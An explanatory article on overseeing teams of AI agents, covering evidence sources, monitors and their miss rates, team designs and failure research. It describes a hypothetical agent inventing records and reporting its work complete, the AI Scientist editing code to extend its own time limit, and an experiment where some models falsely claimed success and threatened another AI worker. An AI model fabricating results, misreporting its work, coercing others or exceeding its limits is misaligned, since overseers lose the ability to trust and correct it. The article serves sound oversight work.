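# Overseeing a team of AI agents: asking the agents and checking their work

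## What a coordinator needs to know about its agents

Overseeing a team of AI agents means assigning work to several AI systems at once, following their progress, and deciding whether to accept their results. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works on a task over many steps and uses tools to do things like open files, search the web, and run code. The coordinator assigns the work and answers for the result, and can be a person or another agent that reports to a person. An agent that receives its task from a coordinator is a subordinate agent, or "subagent" in vendors' manuals.

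Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of several instead of choosing one. The most useful definition for a supervisor comes from Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An engineer can inspect and test the steps of an ordinary program before it runs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar point in *The Oversight Fallacy*, where they say that people who use agents hand over both the task and the judgment about how to do it.

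Teams of agents are still fairly uncommon in business. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026, and 15% reported scaled use of several agents working together. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share among all firms is presumably lower. Where teams do exist they can be large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes sessions with tens to hundreds of subagents at once, among them a rewrite of the software package Bun in another programming language, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. Anthropic's own staff run far more than that across the company: about 30,000 agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

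### Splitting a task and getting a report back

The mechanics of coordinating agents are simple. In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, a user asks for a review of a software change on six points, from security to maintainability. Codex starts one subagent per point, waits for all six to finish, and combines their findings into one answer.

Very little information passes between a coordinator and its subagents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a set-up in which a subagent normally starts without the coordinator's conversation or findings. The subagent has its own standing instructions and tools, and the coordinator sends it a single written prompt. That prompt has to include every file path and earlier decision the subagent needs. The coordinator gets back only the subagent's final message, without the searches, opened files or failed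 attempts behind it. The coordinator may then condense that message again for the user.

Developers deliberately have agents return summaries to the coordinator instead of their full work. A language model works from a limited stretch of text, its context, and becomes less reliable as that text fills up with test logs and exploration notes. OpenAI's guide to the concepts behind Codex's teams, also titled *Subagents*, recommends summaries for this reason. They keep the coordinator's context clear but leave out details of the work. Those details can still be retrieved, but someone has to look for them. Codex lets a user open any agent's thread, and Anthropic's software labels each subagent's messages so that a program can collect them.

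A small example shows what can go wrong. A coordinator has annual filings from 1,000 companies and wants the revenue and net profit from each in one table. It gives 100 filings to each of ten agents. Every agent opens its filings with a file reader, a tool that turns a document into text, and writes one record per filing, which makes 1,000 records in all. The file reader of one agent, agent 7, is broken. It returns a blank page for every document and no error message. Agent 7 writes 100 records anyway, with plausible figures that it has made up, and reports its batch complete. (This is not far-fetched, since experiments have caught agents hiding failed steps.)

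The coordinator now has ten reports that look alike, but it doesn't know agent 7's operating state. An agent's operating state at a given moment covers whether it is running, what it is doing, whether its tools work and whether it is staying within its instructions.

### Five questions

"Is agent 7 working?" can mean at least four things: whether the agent is running, whether it is making progress, whether it is following its instructions, and whether its result is correct. A coordinator also needs to know whether all ten agents together are doing what the user asked for. Knowing the answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others.

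Whether an agent is running is the easiest thing to find out, though "running" can mean more than one thing. Foster points out that an agent may be "running" while it holds its state and waits for an occasion to act, even though it is computing nothing. It may also have started other agents that continue after it stops. Ordinary software can report most of this without asking the agent. Anthropic offers a screen that lists every session with its state and marks those that need a person's input. Agent 7 would appear there as active, and later as finished, just like the other nine.

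Progress is harder to judge, because an agent can be busy for hours and get nowhere. Computer scientists call "it will eventually finish" a liveness property, a claim that something good will happen sooner or later. Waiting can't disprove such a claim, because the good thing may still happen. Coordinators therefore set a deadline. Codex has an experimental mode for large batches in which each agent gets 1,800 seconds by default. A coordinator could also count finished records. By that count agent 7 is doing well, and it may even be ahead of the others, because blank pages are quick to read. But the count only measures records written, and agent 7 is writing records without reading any filings.

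A coordinator needs to know whether each agent is keeping to its instructions. Foster separates what an agent can do from what it has authority to do, so being able to delete a database does not give an agent permission to delete it. Passi and Singh recount an early case involving the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. Its developers put a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, but the developers wanted it to make the experiment shorter. The system had not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Such episodes seem to be common in business as well. In a survey commissioned by Dataiku, 80% of chief information officers in the United Arab Emirates had seen an agent act against company intent or policy while staying within its technical parameters, according to The National's *UAE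 among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because Dataiku sells tools for managing agents.

Whether agent 7 followed its instructions depends on how the coordinator reads them. The agent opened only its own files, used only permitted tools, and delivered records in the right format. It would pass a permissions check, but its task was to extract figures from filings, and it extracted none. If the coordinator had added "leave the record empty if you cannot read the filing", anyone who saw the blank pages would recognize the breach.

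Whether the result is correct is a separate question from whether the agent followed its instructions. An agent can follow them and still deliver a wrong figure, for example by copying a misprint from a filing. It may also deliver the right figure while breaking them, by skipping a famous company's filing and recalling the revenue from its training data. A smooth run is weak evidence that the result is correct. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, and they describe agents that appeared to complete a task until closer review showed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. They argue that verifying an agent's work means checking both that its tools ran without error and that the model chose the right actions. Agent 7 fails both checks, but the 100 finished records don't reveal either failure.

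A team can fail even when each agent does its own work correctly. Suppose all ten file readers had worked, but four agents entered revenue in thousands of dollars and six in millions because the prompt did not mention units. Each agent would have read its filings correctly, but the table would be useless. Passi and Singh list such breakdowns among the ordinary failures of teams, as when one agent passes incomplete information to another or does not ask for what it needs. Foster adds that a bad outcome can result from decisions that were each reasonable given what the agent knew. A coordinator that verifies its agents one at a time can miss these failures. In the case with the broken reader, the team's failure is simpler. The user asked for 1,000 companies' figures and got 900, plus 100 made-up figures in the same columns.

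Codex's batch mode has sensible safeguards against missing and malformed answers, but they can miss wrong ones. It starts one agent for each row of a table, so in the example it would give each agent one filing instead of 100. Every agent must report exactly once, and if one exits without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error. The user can also specify the fields each answer must contain. An agent with a broken file reader would still pass these checks if it reported on time with a number in every required field.

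### Where the evidence comes from

A coordinator can draw on six kinds of evidence. How much it can trust each kind depends more on who produces it than on what it contains.

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What it would hold for agent 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: anything an agent says about its own work, unprompted or in answer to a question | The agent | "Batch complete, 100 of 100" |
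| Chain of thought: text the model writes for itself while reasoning, before it acts or answers | The agent's model | Perhaps a remark about blank pages, perhaps nothing |
| Action record: the log of the agent's tool calls, their results and its messages | The surrounding software | 100 calls to the file reader, each with a blank page in return |
| Internal activity: the numbers inside the model's network as it computes | The model's computation, captured by whoever runs the model | Signals that need special methods to interpret |
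| Results: the work the agent delivers | The agent | 100 complete, plausible records |
| The state of the outside world | People and systems outside the team | The 100 filings, with figures that do not match |

An agent writes both its results and its self-report. When agent 7's covering note agrees with its table, that agreement does not confirm the figures, because whatever led the agent to invent them could also lead it to say they are accurate. The agent also writes its chain of thought, but it does so while working out an answer rather than reporting to the coordinator, so it may be more candid there.

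The action record is more reliable, provided the agent cannot edit it, because the software records each call and its result regardless of what the agent later reports. However, the log also contains the agent's own messages, and being stored there does not make a claim more reliable. A call can also run without an error and still fail to do its job. A hurried reader who saw 100 calls to the file reader with no errors would conclude that agent 7 had read 100 filings, but someone who read the contents of the log would see the blank pages.

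The filings are the best evidence in this example because the companies wrote them before the agents started, and no agent can change what the companies reported. An audit checks an agent's results against evidence like this, which did not come from that agent. The checker also needs its own way to access the evidence, because a second agent that rereads the filings through the same broken file reader will see the same blank pages.

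Outside the example, evidence can be hard to get. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients and pull their credit histories. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the data about what those agents did is spread across organisations that do not share it. Such a bank might get each agent's self-report within a second but be unable to check it until much later, if ever.

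### Misses and false alarms

Any check on an agent can err by letting bad work through or by flagging good work. The miss rate is the share of bad work that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good work that it flags, so the two rates have different denominators.

A monitor is a program or model that reads agents' records or reasoning and raises an alarm. For example, a monitor might flag any record in which revenue looks out of line with the company's previous year. Suppose there are 100 invented records and 900 sound ones. The monitor flags 80 of the invented records and misses 20, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 45 of the sound records, from companies that had an unusual year, so its false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. A person who reviews the flags has 125 records to look at, of which 45 are fine.

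If agent 7's file reader instead breaks late, the agent invents only its last ten records. With the same error rates as before, the monitor catches eight of the ten and flags about 50 of the 990 sound records. About 50 of the 58 flags are now false, so the reviewer spends most of the afternoon checking companies whose records are sound. This matters because, as Anthropic advises engineers, the practical limit on a team is how much work one person can review properly.

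It helps to count the flags by agent. If agent 7 invented all 100 of its records, it has 80 flags and each of the other nine agents has about five, so the coordinator can tell that the whole batch is bad without finding the 20 unflagged records. If agent 7 invented only ten, it has 12 or 13 flags against about five for each of the others, and a coordinator could easily attribute the difference to an unusual set of companies.

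## Choosing who supervises whom

In the filings example, the coordinator could count flags by agent because it knew which agent had written each record. A team's structure determines how much information like this a coordinator can see, and it affects how far one agent's mistake spreads before anyone notices.

### Five designs

In the simplest design, a coordinator splits the task, each agent does its part without contact with the others, and a final step merges the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a strict version in which the merging step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. The coordinator of such a team sees little besides the finished results, and it has no disagreements to notice unless it gives two agents the same work.

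A central coordinator stays involved throughout the work. It hands out subtasks, reads the results, and can ask for another round before it combines the answers. The agents communicate only with the coordinator, which can compare their answers and notice when one differs from the rest. But because everything passes through the coordinator, the whole team is affected if it misreads a result or runs short of context.

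A hierarchy puts AI managers between the coordinator and the workers. Each manager receives a share of the task, divides it among its own agents, and returns one report. With ten managers of ten agents each, the coordinator reads ten reports instead of 100, but it doesn't see what the workers wrote unless it checks.

Agents can also check one another as peers. In Kim and colleagues' version, every agent could message every other agent, and the team debated in rounds until it reached a consensus. The coordinator sees the agreed answer and, if the software keeps the messages, the objections raised during the debate.

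The last option is a supervising agent that does none of the task itself. It follows the other agents' actions as they happen, seeing their tool calls and results as well as their final messages, and steps in when something looks wrong.

### How errors spread

A task that depends on many agents can go wrong in many places. If each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a mistake that spoils the final result, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one agent makes such a mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If n agents each fail with probability p, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives this bound for independent teams and adds a term for a central coordinator that catches a share d of the mistakes, which lowers each agent's effective failure rate to p(1 − d). A coordinator that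 catches half of them would reduce the 40% to about 22%. The calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes have a common cause, such as one faulty tool that all ten agents use.

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They gave each team the same tools, prompts and total computing budget as a single agent working alone. Their best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams.

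The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are Kim and colleagues' estimates, from the records of the runs, of how much extra computation came from failures of coordination. They do not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. On whole tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The extra-work measure is also a little odd, because independent agents have by far the highest factor even though they don't coordinate at all and their rate of coordination failures in the same study is zero.

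| Structure | Tasks solved, average of six benchmarks | Rounds of reasoning per task | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Central coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, a central coordinator did about as well as a single agent but took nearly four times as many rounds. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other features of coordination, the amount of extra work had no significant link with success.

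Their counts of factual errors are better evidence for checking. Teams with a coordinator or peer debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where structured numbers are easy to compare. Independent teams made 4.6% more than a single agent. The central coordinator was especially good at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use something the team has already established. The omission rate was 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% in independent teams. But coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% to 12.4% when agents under a coordinator could also message each other.

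The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the financial benchmark, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because agents could research regulation, company filings and operations in parallel. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks in which each step depends on the one before, single agents solved 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17%. In one run, a coordinator assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the only step needed.

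The study's most reliable statistical finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all at least a year old. Newer models presumably pass that threshold on more tasks, which would strengthen the case for using one agent.

In some teams, the agents work as a chain, each building on the previous agent's output. Experiments in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) showed that an early error in such a team spreads one step at a time. In a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a chain never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team ended with a confident probability. Peer review can fail too, as in another case from the same paper, where one agent held the correct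 minority view and dropped it after its peers criticized it. A coordinator who saw only the final consensus would not have known that any agent had disagreed.

### Where teams break down

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of team failures so far, drawn from seven popular frameworks for running several agents together. It sorts the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which came from a close analysis of 150 records of teams at work. The collection had grown to more than 1,600 annotated records by the time the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference. A language model did most of the labelling, so the shares below are estimates.

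Cemri and colleagues trace about 44% of the failures to the design of the system, as when an agent departs from the task it was given, repeats steps, or loses the history of the conversation. Another 32% or so arise between agents, for example when one ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification. The remaining 24% are failures of verification, where the team checked its output badly or not at all. (An earlier version, based on a little over 200 records, had 42%, 37% and 21%, and later works such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote those figures.)

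The shares show how failures divide up, so a coordinator can't use them to work out how often teams fail. They do suggest that a better checker is only part of the answer. A checker at the end may well catch a mistake that began with an unclear instruction, but by then the team has to redo the work.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, because a benchmark score shows that an agent failed but not why. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their information private. Some of the original failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't happen there because the agents never had one. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse. A coordinator that delegates to another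 company's agent should therefore expect somewhat different problems from those within its own team.

### A supervisor outside the work

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), is a worked example of an agent that only supervises. It would be expensive for a language model to read every action in a team, so a set of simple rules decides when to call it. There are three triggers:

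- A tool or a piece of code returns an explicit error.
- An agent falls into a wasteful pattern, such as paging down through a document again and again instead of searching it.
- A tool returns a very long or cluttered text, such as the raw code of a web page.

The supervisor then receives the overall task, the agent's own task and a record of the agent's recent actions. It can also read the record of all the agents' interactions to diagnose waste across the team.

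The supervisor can respond in four ways. It can approve, which lets a repetitive but useful process continue. It can guide the agent by adding a short hint to what the agent has just read. It can correct an observation by replacing a tool's output with a cleaned or corrected version. Or it can run a verification, in which another agent checks facts or debugs the problem and returns a result. The options depend on the trigger. The supervisor can approve only when the trigger is a wasteful pattern, and its only other option then is guidance. It always corrects the observation when text is too long, and it can respond to an explicit error with guidance, correction or verification.

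Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor mainly on GAIA, a benchmark of general problem-solving. They added it to Smolagent, an existing framework for agent teams, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. The team solved 50.91% of tasks at the first attempt both with and without the supervisor. With the supervisor, it used 29.68% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, down from about 528,000 per task to 371,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 19.2% to 26.9% at the hardest level and fell from 53.5% to 51.2% at the middle level.

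The supervisor reduced the team's token use without making it right more often. That is useful, but it differs from catching bad work. Another framework in the same comparison, AWorld, solved 60% of the tasks with about 128,000 tokens each and no SupervisorAgent, although Lin and colleagues picked Smolagent partly because it does not rely on powerful external tools. Correcting observations is also risky, because if the supervisor garbles a tool's output, the agent will work from the garbled version, and a coordinator would have to find the original to see what happened.

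### When the manager reports

A manager's report is a self-report, and much of its information about the manager's agents comes from their self-reports. If ten agents each write "batch complete", the manager can truthfully write that it received ten complete batches, but this doesn't tell the coordinator whether the figures are real. The manager may also leave out a warning when it shortens the agents' reports, or claim a success that never happened.

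Researchers tested that last possibility in 2026. They placed a model in a fictional analytics company where it needed another AI worker, Atlas, to do a simple piece of work. Atlas politely refused every time. The model could write to Atlas again, report the task as done, or report it as failed. They tested six models on ten office tasks, three times each, for 30 conversations per model in each version of the experiment.

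Without an explicit way to report failure, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely told the human that the task was done in at least 20 of 30 conversations. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. When the models could report failure explicitly, Grok made no false claims and Gemini made one in 30 conversations. Removing a warning that the model would be taken off the account if the task failed also reduced Gemini's false claims, from at least 20 to 5 in 30, but Grok's rate stayed about the same.

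The experiment also measured how much pressure the models applied. The four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, and the two Claude models did so in one of 60. In versions that hid the scoring scale from the models, the same four made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations when called peers and in 166 of 240 when called managers. Instructing the models not to coerce stopped the threats entirely. Pressure matters for oversight because a subordinate under threat may find it easier to claim success than to admit a problem, though the experiment did not test that.

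These numbers don't show how often managers lie in ordinary use. The researchers designed the situation to bring out coercion and deception, used one fictional company, and kept nearly the same subordinate throughout. DeepSeek's visible reasoning suggested that it recognised a test in 10 of 30 conversations in one version. Newer models have since come out. Still, the remedy takes almost no effort. A coordinator can give every manager a field for "could not complete" and make clear that using it is acceptable.

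Economists have long studied supervisors who need supervising themselves. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models this problem mathematically. A system designer chooses how many agents to use and how to reward them, but cannot observe what each agent does. Each agent i decides how much resource eᵢ to put into the work, at a cost of ½cᵢeᵢ², where a lower cᵢ means a more efficient agent. Doubling eᵢ therefore quadruples the cost. The designer takes other conditions as given, including how uncertain the environment is and how well teams coordinate.

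Ray's main result is that when those conditions change, the designer should change the size of the team and leave the rewards as they are. This still holds when the designer adds a supervising agent, which gets a clearer signal of the workers' performance the more it spends on monitoring. The supervisor has interests of its own, so the designer has to reward it for watching carefully. If supervisors and workers differ in quality, it is efficient to pair the best supervisors with the best workers.

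The model is theoretical and describes agents that adjust their effort to rewards. It may fit systems learning by reinforcement better than prompted language models, so any team size based on it would need testing. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on where to put a strong language model when only one is available. On a web-browsing benchmark, strong workers under a weaker coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families.

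### Putting a person above the hierarchy

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a way for a person to supervise an AI manager without relying only on its summary. The user describes a task, and the manager turns it into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary for a trip. Each goal comes with conditions that a program can check, and the user can correct the goals before any work starts. The manager then assigns the work to other agents, and a verifier compares their results with the conditions.

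The verifier reports whether each goal has been met and scores it. The score is the share of hard conditions satisfied, plus a chosen weight times the share of soft conditions satisfied. If a flight lands after the start of a show the user wanted to see, the screen marks the two goals as conflicting and shows possible fixes. Only the affected part of the work pauses while the user decides.

This has an advantage over a manager's own account, because the user and the system agree on the conditions before the work begins. But the details of the work are hidden by default, and Zhou argues that the steps behind an achieved goal should stay hidden. Hiding them saves the user's attention when the conditions are good, but if the conditions are too weak, the screen shows success and the user has no reason to look further. Nobody has yet shown how well people catch failures with OrchVis. Zhou reports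 no evaluation and leaves benchmark tests and user studies to future work.

### Which design suits the filings?

The example suits independent agents because reading one company's filing does not depend on reading another's. The agents can work at the same time without communicating. But if the final step only joins their ten tables, the result will include agent 7's invented figures and any mix-up between thousands and millions.

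A central coordinator could catch the inconsistent units quite easily, because some batches would show revenues about a thousand times larger than the others. It could then send those batches back. Agent 7's figures are plausible, so comparing tables is unlikely to reveal that they are invented. The coordinator would have to open a filing with a working reader. Even one filing from agent 7's batch would probably be enough, since all 100 of its records are invented.

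Managers make little sense for ten agents but might become necessary for several hundred. In that case, each manager should forward the records, with a way to reach the logs, instead of just reporting that its batch is complete.

Peers would help if two agents read each filing and compared their figures, because agent 7 would disagree with its partner on almost every company. This doubles the reading, and the comparison could miss the error if both agents use the same broken file reader. A debate would help much less if no agent reopened the filings.

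A separate supervisor could catch the fault earliest, after the first few blank pages, but SupervisorAgent's triggers might miss it. A blank page produces no error message and isn't long enough to trigger the length rule. A hundred similar calls in a row could trigger the repetition rule, but reading filings is repetitive work, so the supervisor might reasonably approve it. An extra rule that flags empty tool results would catch this particular fault.

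The result of OrchVis's check would depend on the conditions the user had agreed to. The condition "1,000 records, each with revenue and net profit" would be met, but agent 7 would fail "Each figure appears in the company's filing", provided the verifier could read the filings itself.

For this job, the sensible choice is probably a central coordinator over agents that otherwise work independently. The setup would include the rule against empty results, and the coordinator would open a few filings from each batch itself.

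## What an agent's answer can prove

A coordinator can ask an agent at any time whether its work is going well, and asking takes almost no effort. If agent 7 replies "all is well", the coordinator knows that agent 7 is running and can answer messages. Whether the coordinator has also learned anything about the filings depends on what agent 7 based its answer on.

### Heartbeats and gray failure

Engineers had this problem with ordinary computers long before AI agents existed. In a large system, each machine usually sends a heartbeat, a short automatic message at regular intervals. If the heartbeats stop, other software restarts the machine or moves its work elsewhere. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes how a heartbeat can mislead. One part of a program may handle customers' requests while another part sends the heartbeats. If the first part gets stuck and the heartbeats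 continue, the monitoring software still classifies the program as healthy even though customers are getting no service.

Huang and colleagues call this a gray failure. It occurs when at least one of a system's users observes that the system is unhealthy while its own failure monitoring shows it as healthy. They call the gap between the two views differential observability. They drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and blame gray failure for most cloud incidents.

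In one type of incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. The software managing the machine didn't detect the failure, because the machine's heartbeats still reached it by a local route that didn't use the broken connection. Nobody repaired the machine until a customer complained.

A status question to agent 7 has the same weakness. The agent can answer it using its working model and message channel, without using the file reader. Huang and colleagues recommend probes that imitate what users do, such as test messages between servers. For agent 7, a similar probe would be a request to open a filing the coordinator already knows and copy out its first sentence.

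A misleading signal can also make a failure worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending the server data until it crashed. After each restart the server looked healthy, so the manager sent more. When the system finally removed the server, its load moved to others, and they began to fail too. If agent 7 finishes early, a coordinator that trusts it could make a similar mistake and give it another 100 filings.

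The users of a system often notice a fault first, so it helps to collect what they see. In a talk on gray failure, Huang presented Panorama, a system that turns ordinary components into observers of the components they work with. In a team of agents, the agent that uses another's output is well placed to notice problems in it.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) presents a more general principle through the example of a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk, memory, network or software could damage the data. Saltzer and colleagues prefer a check at the end to guarding every step. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. Computer A compares it with the original's checksum, and if they differ, the transfer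 starts again.

This check catches damage from any step. It would be needed even with a perfect network, because the disk or the software could still fail. The end-to-end argument is that only the application at the two ends has the information needed to determine whether the job succeeded, so the final check has to happen there.

An incident at MIT shows what can happen when data isn't checked after it reaches its destination. A network checked data on each hop between its gateways, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. Over time, this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

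Saltzer and colleagues also discuss delivery receipts in ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The network confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. The useful reply was "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the receiving application could send it.

An agent's "done" looks like that reply, but a language model can write it whether or not the work happened. A programmer, by contrast, can make ordinary software send "I did it" only after the data is safely on disk. For agent 7, the equivalent of the checksum is comparing a delivered figure with the one in the filing.

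Earlier checks can still save time. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so resending lost messages along the way is more efficient than resending the whole file. Asking agents questions can save time in the same way. If agent 7 says after three filings that it sees only blank pages, the coordinator avoids wasted work on the other 97. The coordinator still needs the final check to catch agents that don't report such problems.

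### Cheap talk and audits

Unlike a program that sends heartbeats to monitoring software, the senders that economists study have a stake in what the receiver believes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't verify them.

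Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. An agent might say "mostly fine" or "serious trouble", but never that 83% of its records are sound. They also show that messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. If an agent benefits equally from having good and bad work accepted, it will say "all is well" in both cases, and the coordinator learns nothing from its answer.

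The receiver may be able to pay for an audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can see only by paying for an audit. Under the best fixed rule, the first party pays a set amount without an audit when its income is high. When its income is low, it pays less, but only after an audit. This resembles a loan whose lender investigates if the borrower defaults.

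Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit keeps reports honest at a lower cost. As a simplified example, suppose a worker gains G from a false report that nobody checks and loses L if an audit exposes it. If the chance of an audit is p, a false report is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the worker does better by reporting honestly once p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the auditor only has to check slightly more than one report in ten.

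The coordinator should audit agents' reports of success, because an agent is more likely to gain by claiming success than by claiming failure. This is the reverse of Townsend's model, where the lender audits reports of bad results because the borrower gains by claiming to have done badly.

The economic models fit agents in some ways. An agent has usually seen more of its work than the coordinator has, and it can write "done" as easily as "failed". Training may also reward false claims of success if the graders see the report but not the work.

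But the models assume that the sender knows the truth, and agent 7 may have filled in its records without detecting that the pages were blank. They also assume that the sender cares about the consequences. A borrower loses money when an audit exposes a lie, but an AI agent whose parameters stay fixed starts its next job unchanged. Audits can change its behaviour only if developers use the results in training, or if a warning about audits in its instructions has an effect. Audits in Townsend's model also reveal the truth without error, which few checks on agents can do.

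Some models are honest even when lying would seem to benefit them. In the Atlas experiment, for example, four managers never falsely claimed success. Their training may have made false claims unlikely, regardless of the incentives.

A coordinator can also ask for answers that can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie. If an agent must give the page number and source line for every figure it takes from a filing, it can still invent figures, but anyone with the filing can find out in a minute.

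### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model produces a status report the same way it produces any other text, from its context and what it learned in training. Nothing connects the report to the state of the model's work the way a sensor connects a fuel gauge to the tank.

Agent 7's context contains its instructions, its calls to the file reader, the blank pages the reader returned, and the records the agent wrote. If the model uses the blank pages when it answers, it may report the problem. But it also learned in training what a report on a finished batch usually looks like, and it can write one without checking anything.

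A third possible source is the model's internal activity, which researchers call its activations. This source matters most to a coordinator, because the others offer little that it can't get elsewhere. For example, the coordinator can see the blank pages by reading the log. But the log may not show whether the model read a figure off the page or guessed it, and an agent that could examine its own activations might be able to tell. Even then, introspection would not find the fault in agent 7's file reader, which is a separate program outside the model.

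*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report about itself introspective. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may just be repeating its training. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. Finally, the report must come from an internal representation of the state, such as "I am having a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to write "bread". The paper tests this last condition only indirectly.

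### Can models detect changes in their own activations?

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. He first recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection, name the concept, and notice the injection before mentioning the word.

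Claude Opus 4.1, now over a year old, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Some of its failures were odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

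Lindsey also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, which is closer to what a coordinator would ask. Injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In another of his experiments, which is closer to everyday work, he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to use its earlier activations, at least sometimes, to judge whether it meant to write something.

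Other researchers have repeated the main experiment on open models, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, excluding incoherent answers. Neither gave a false alarm in control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is.

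The results also depended heavily on the wording and layer. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to report its own. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials.

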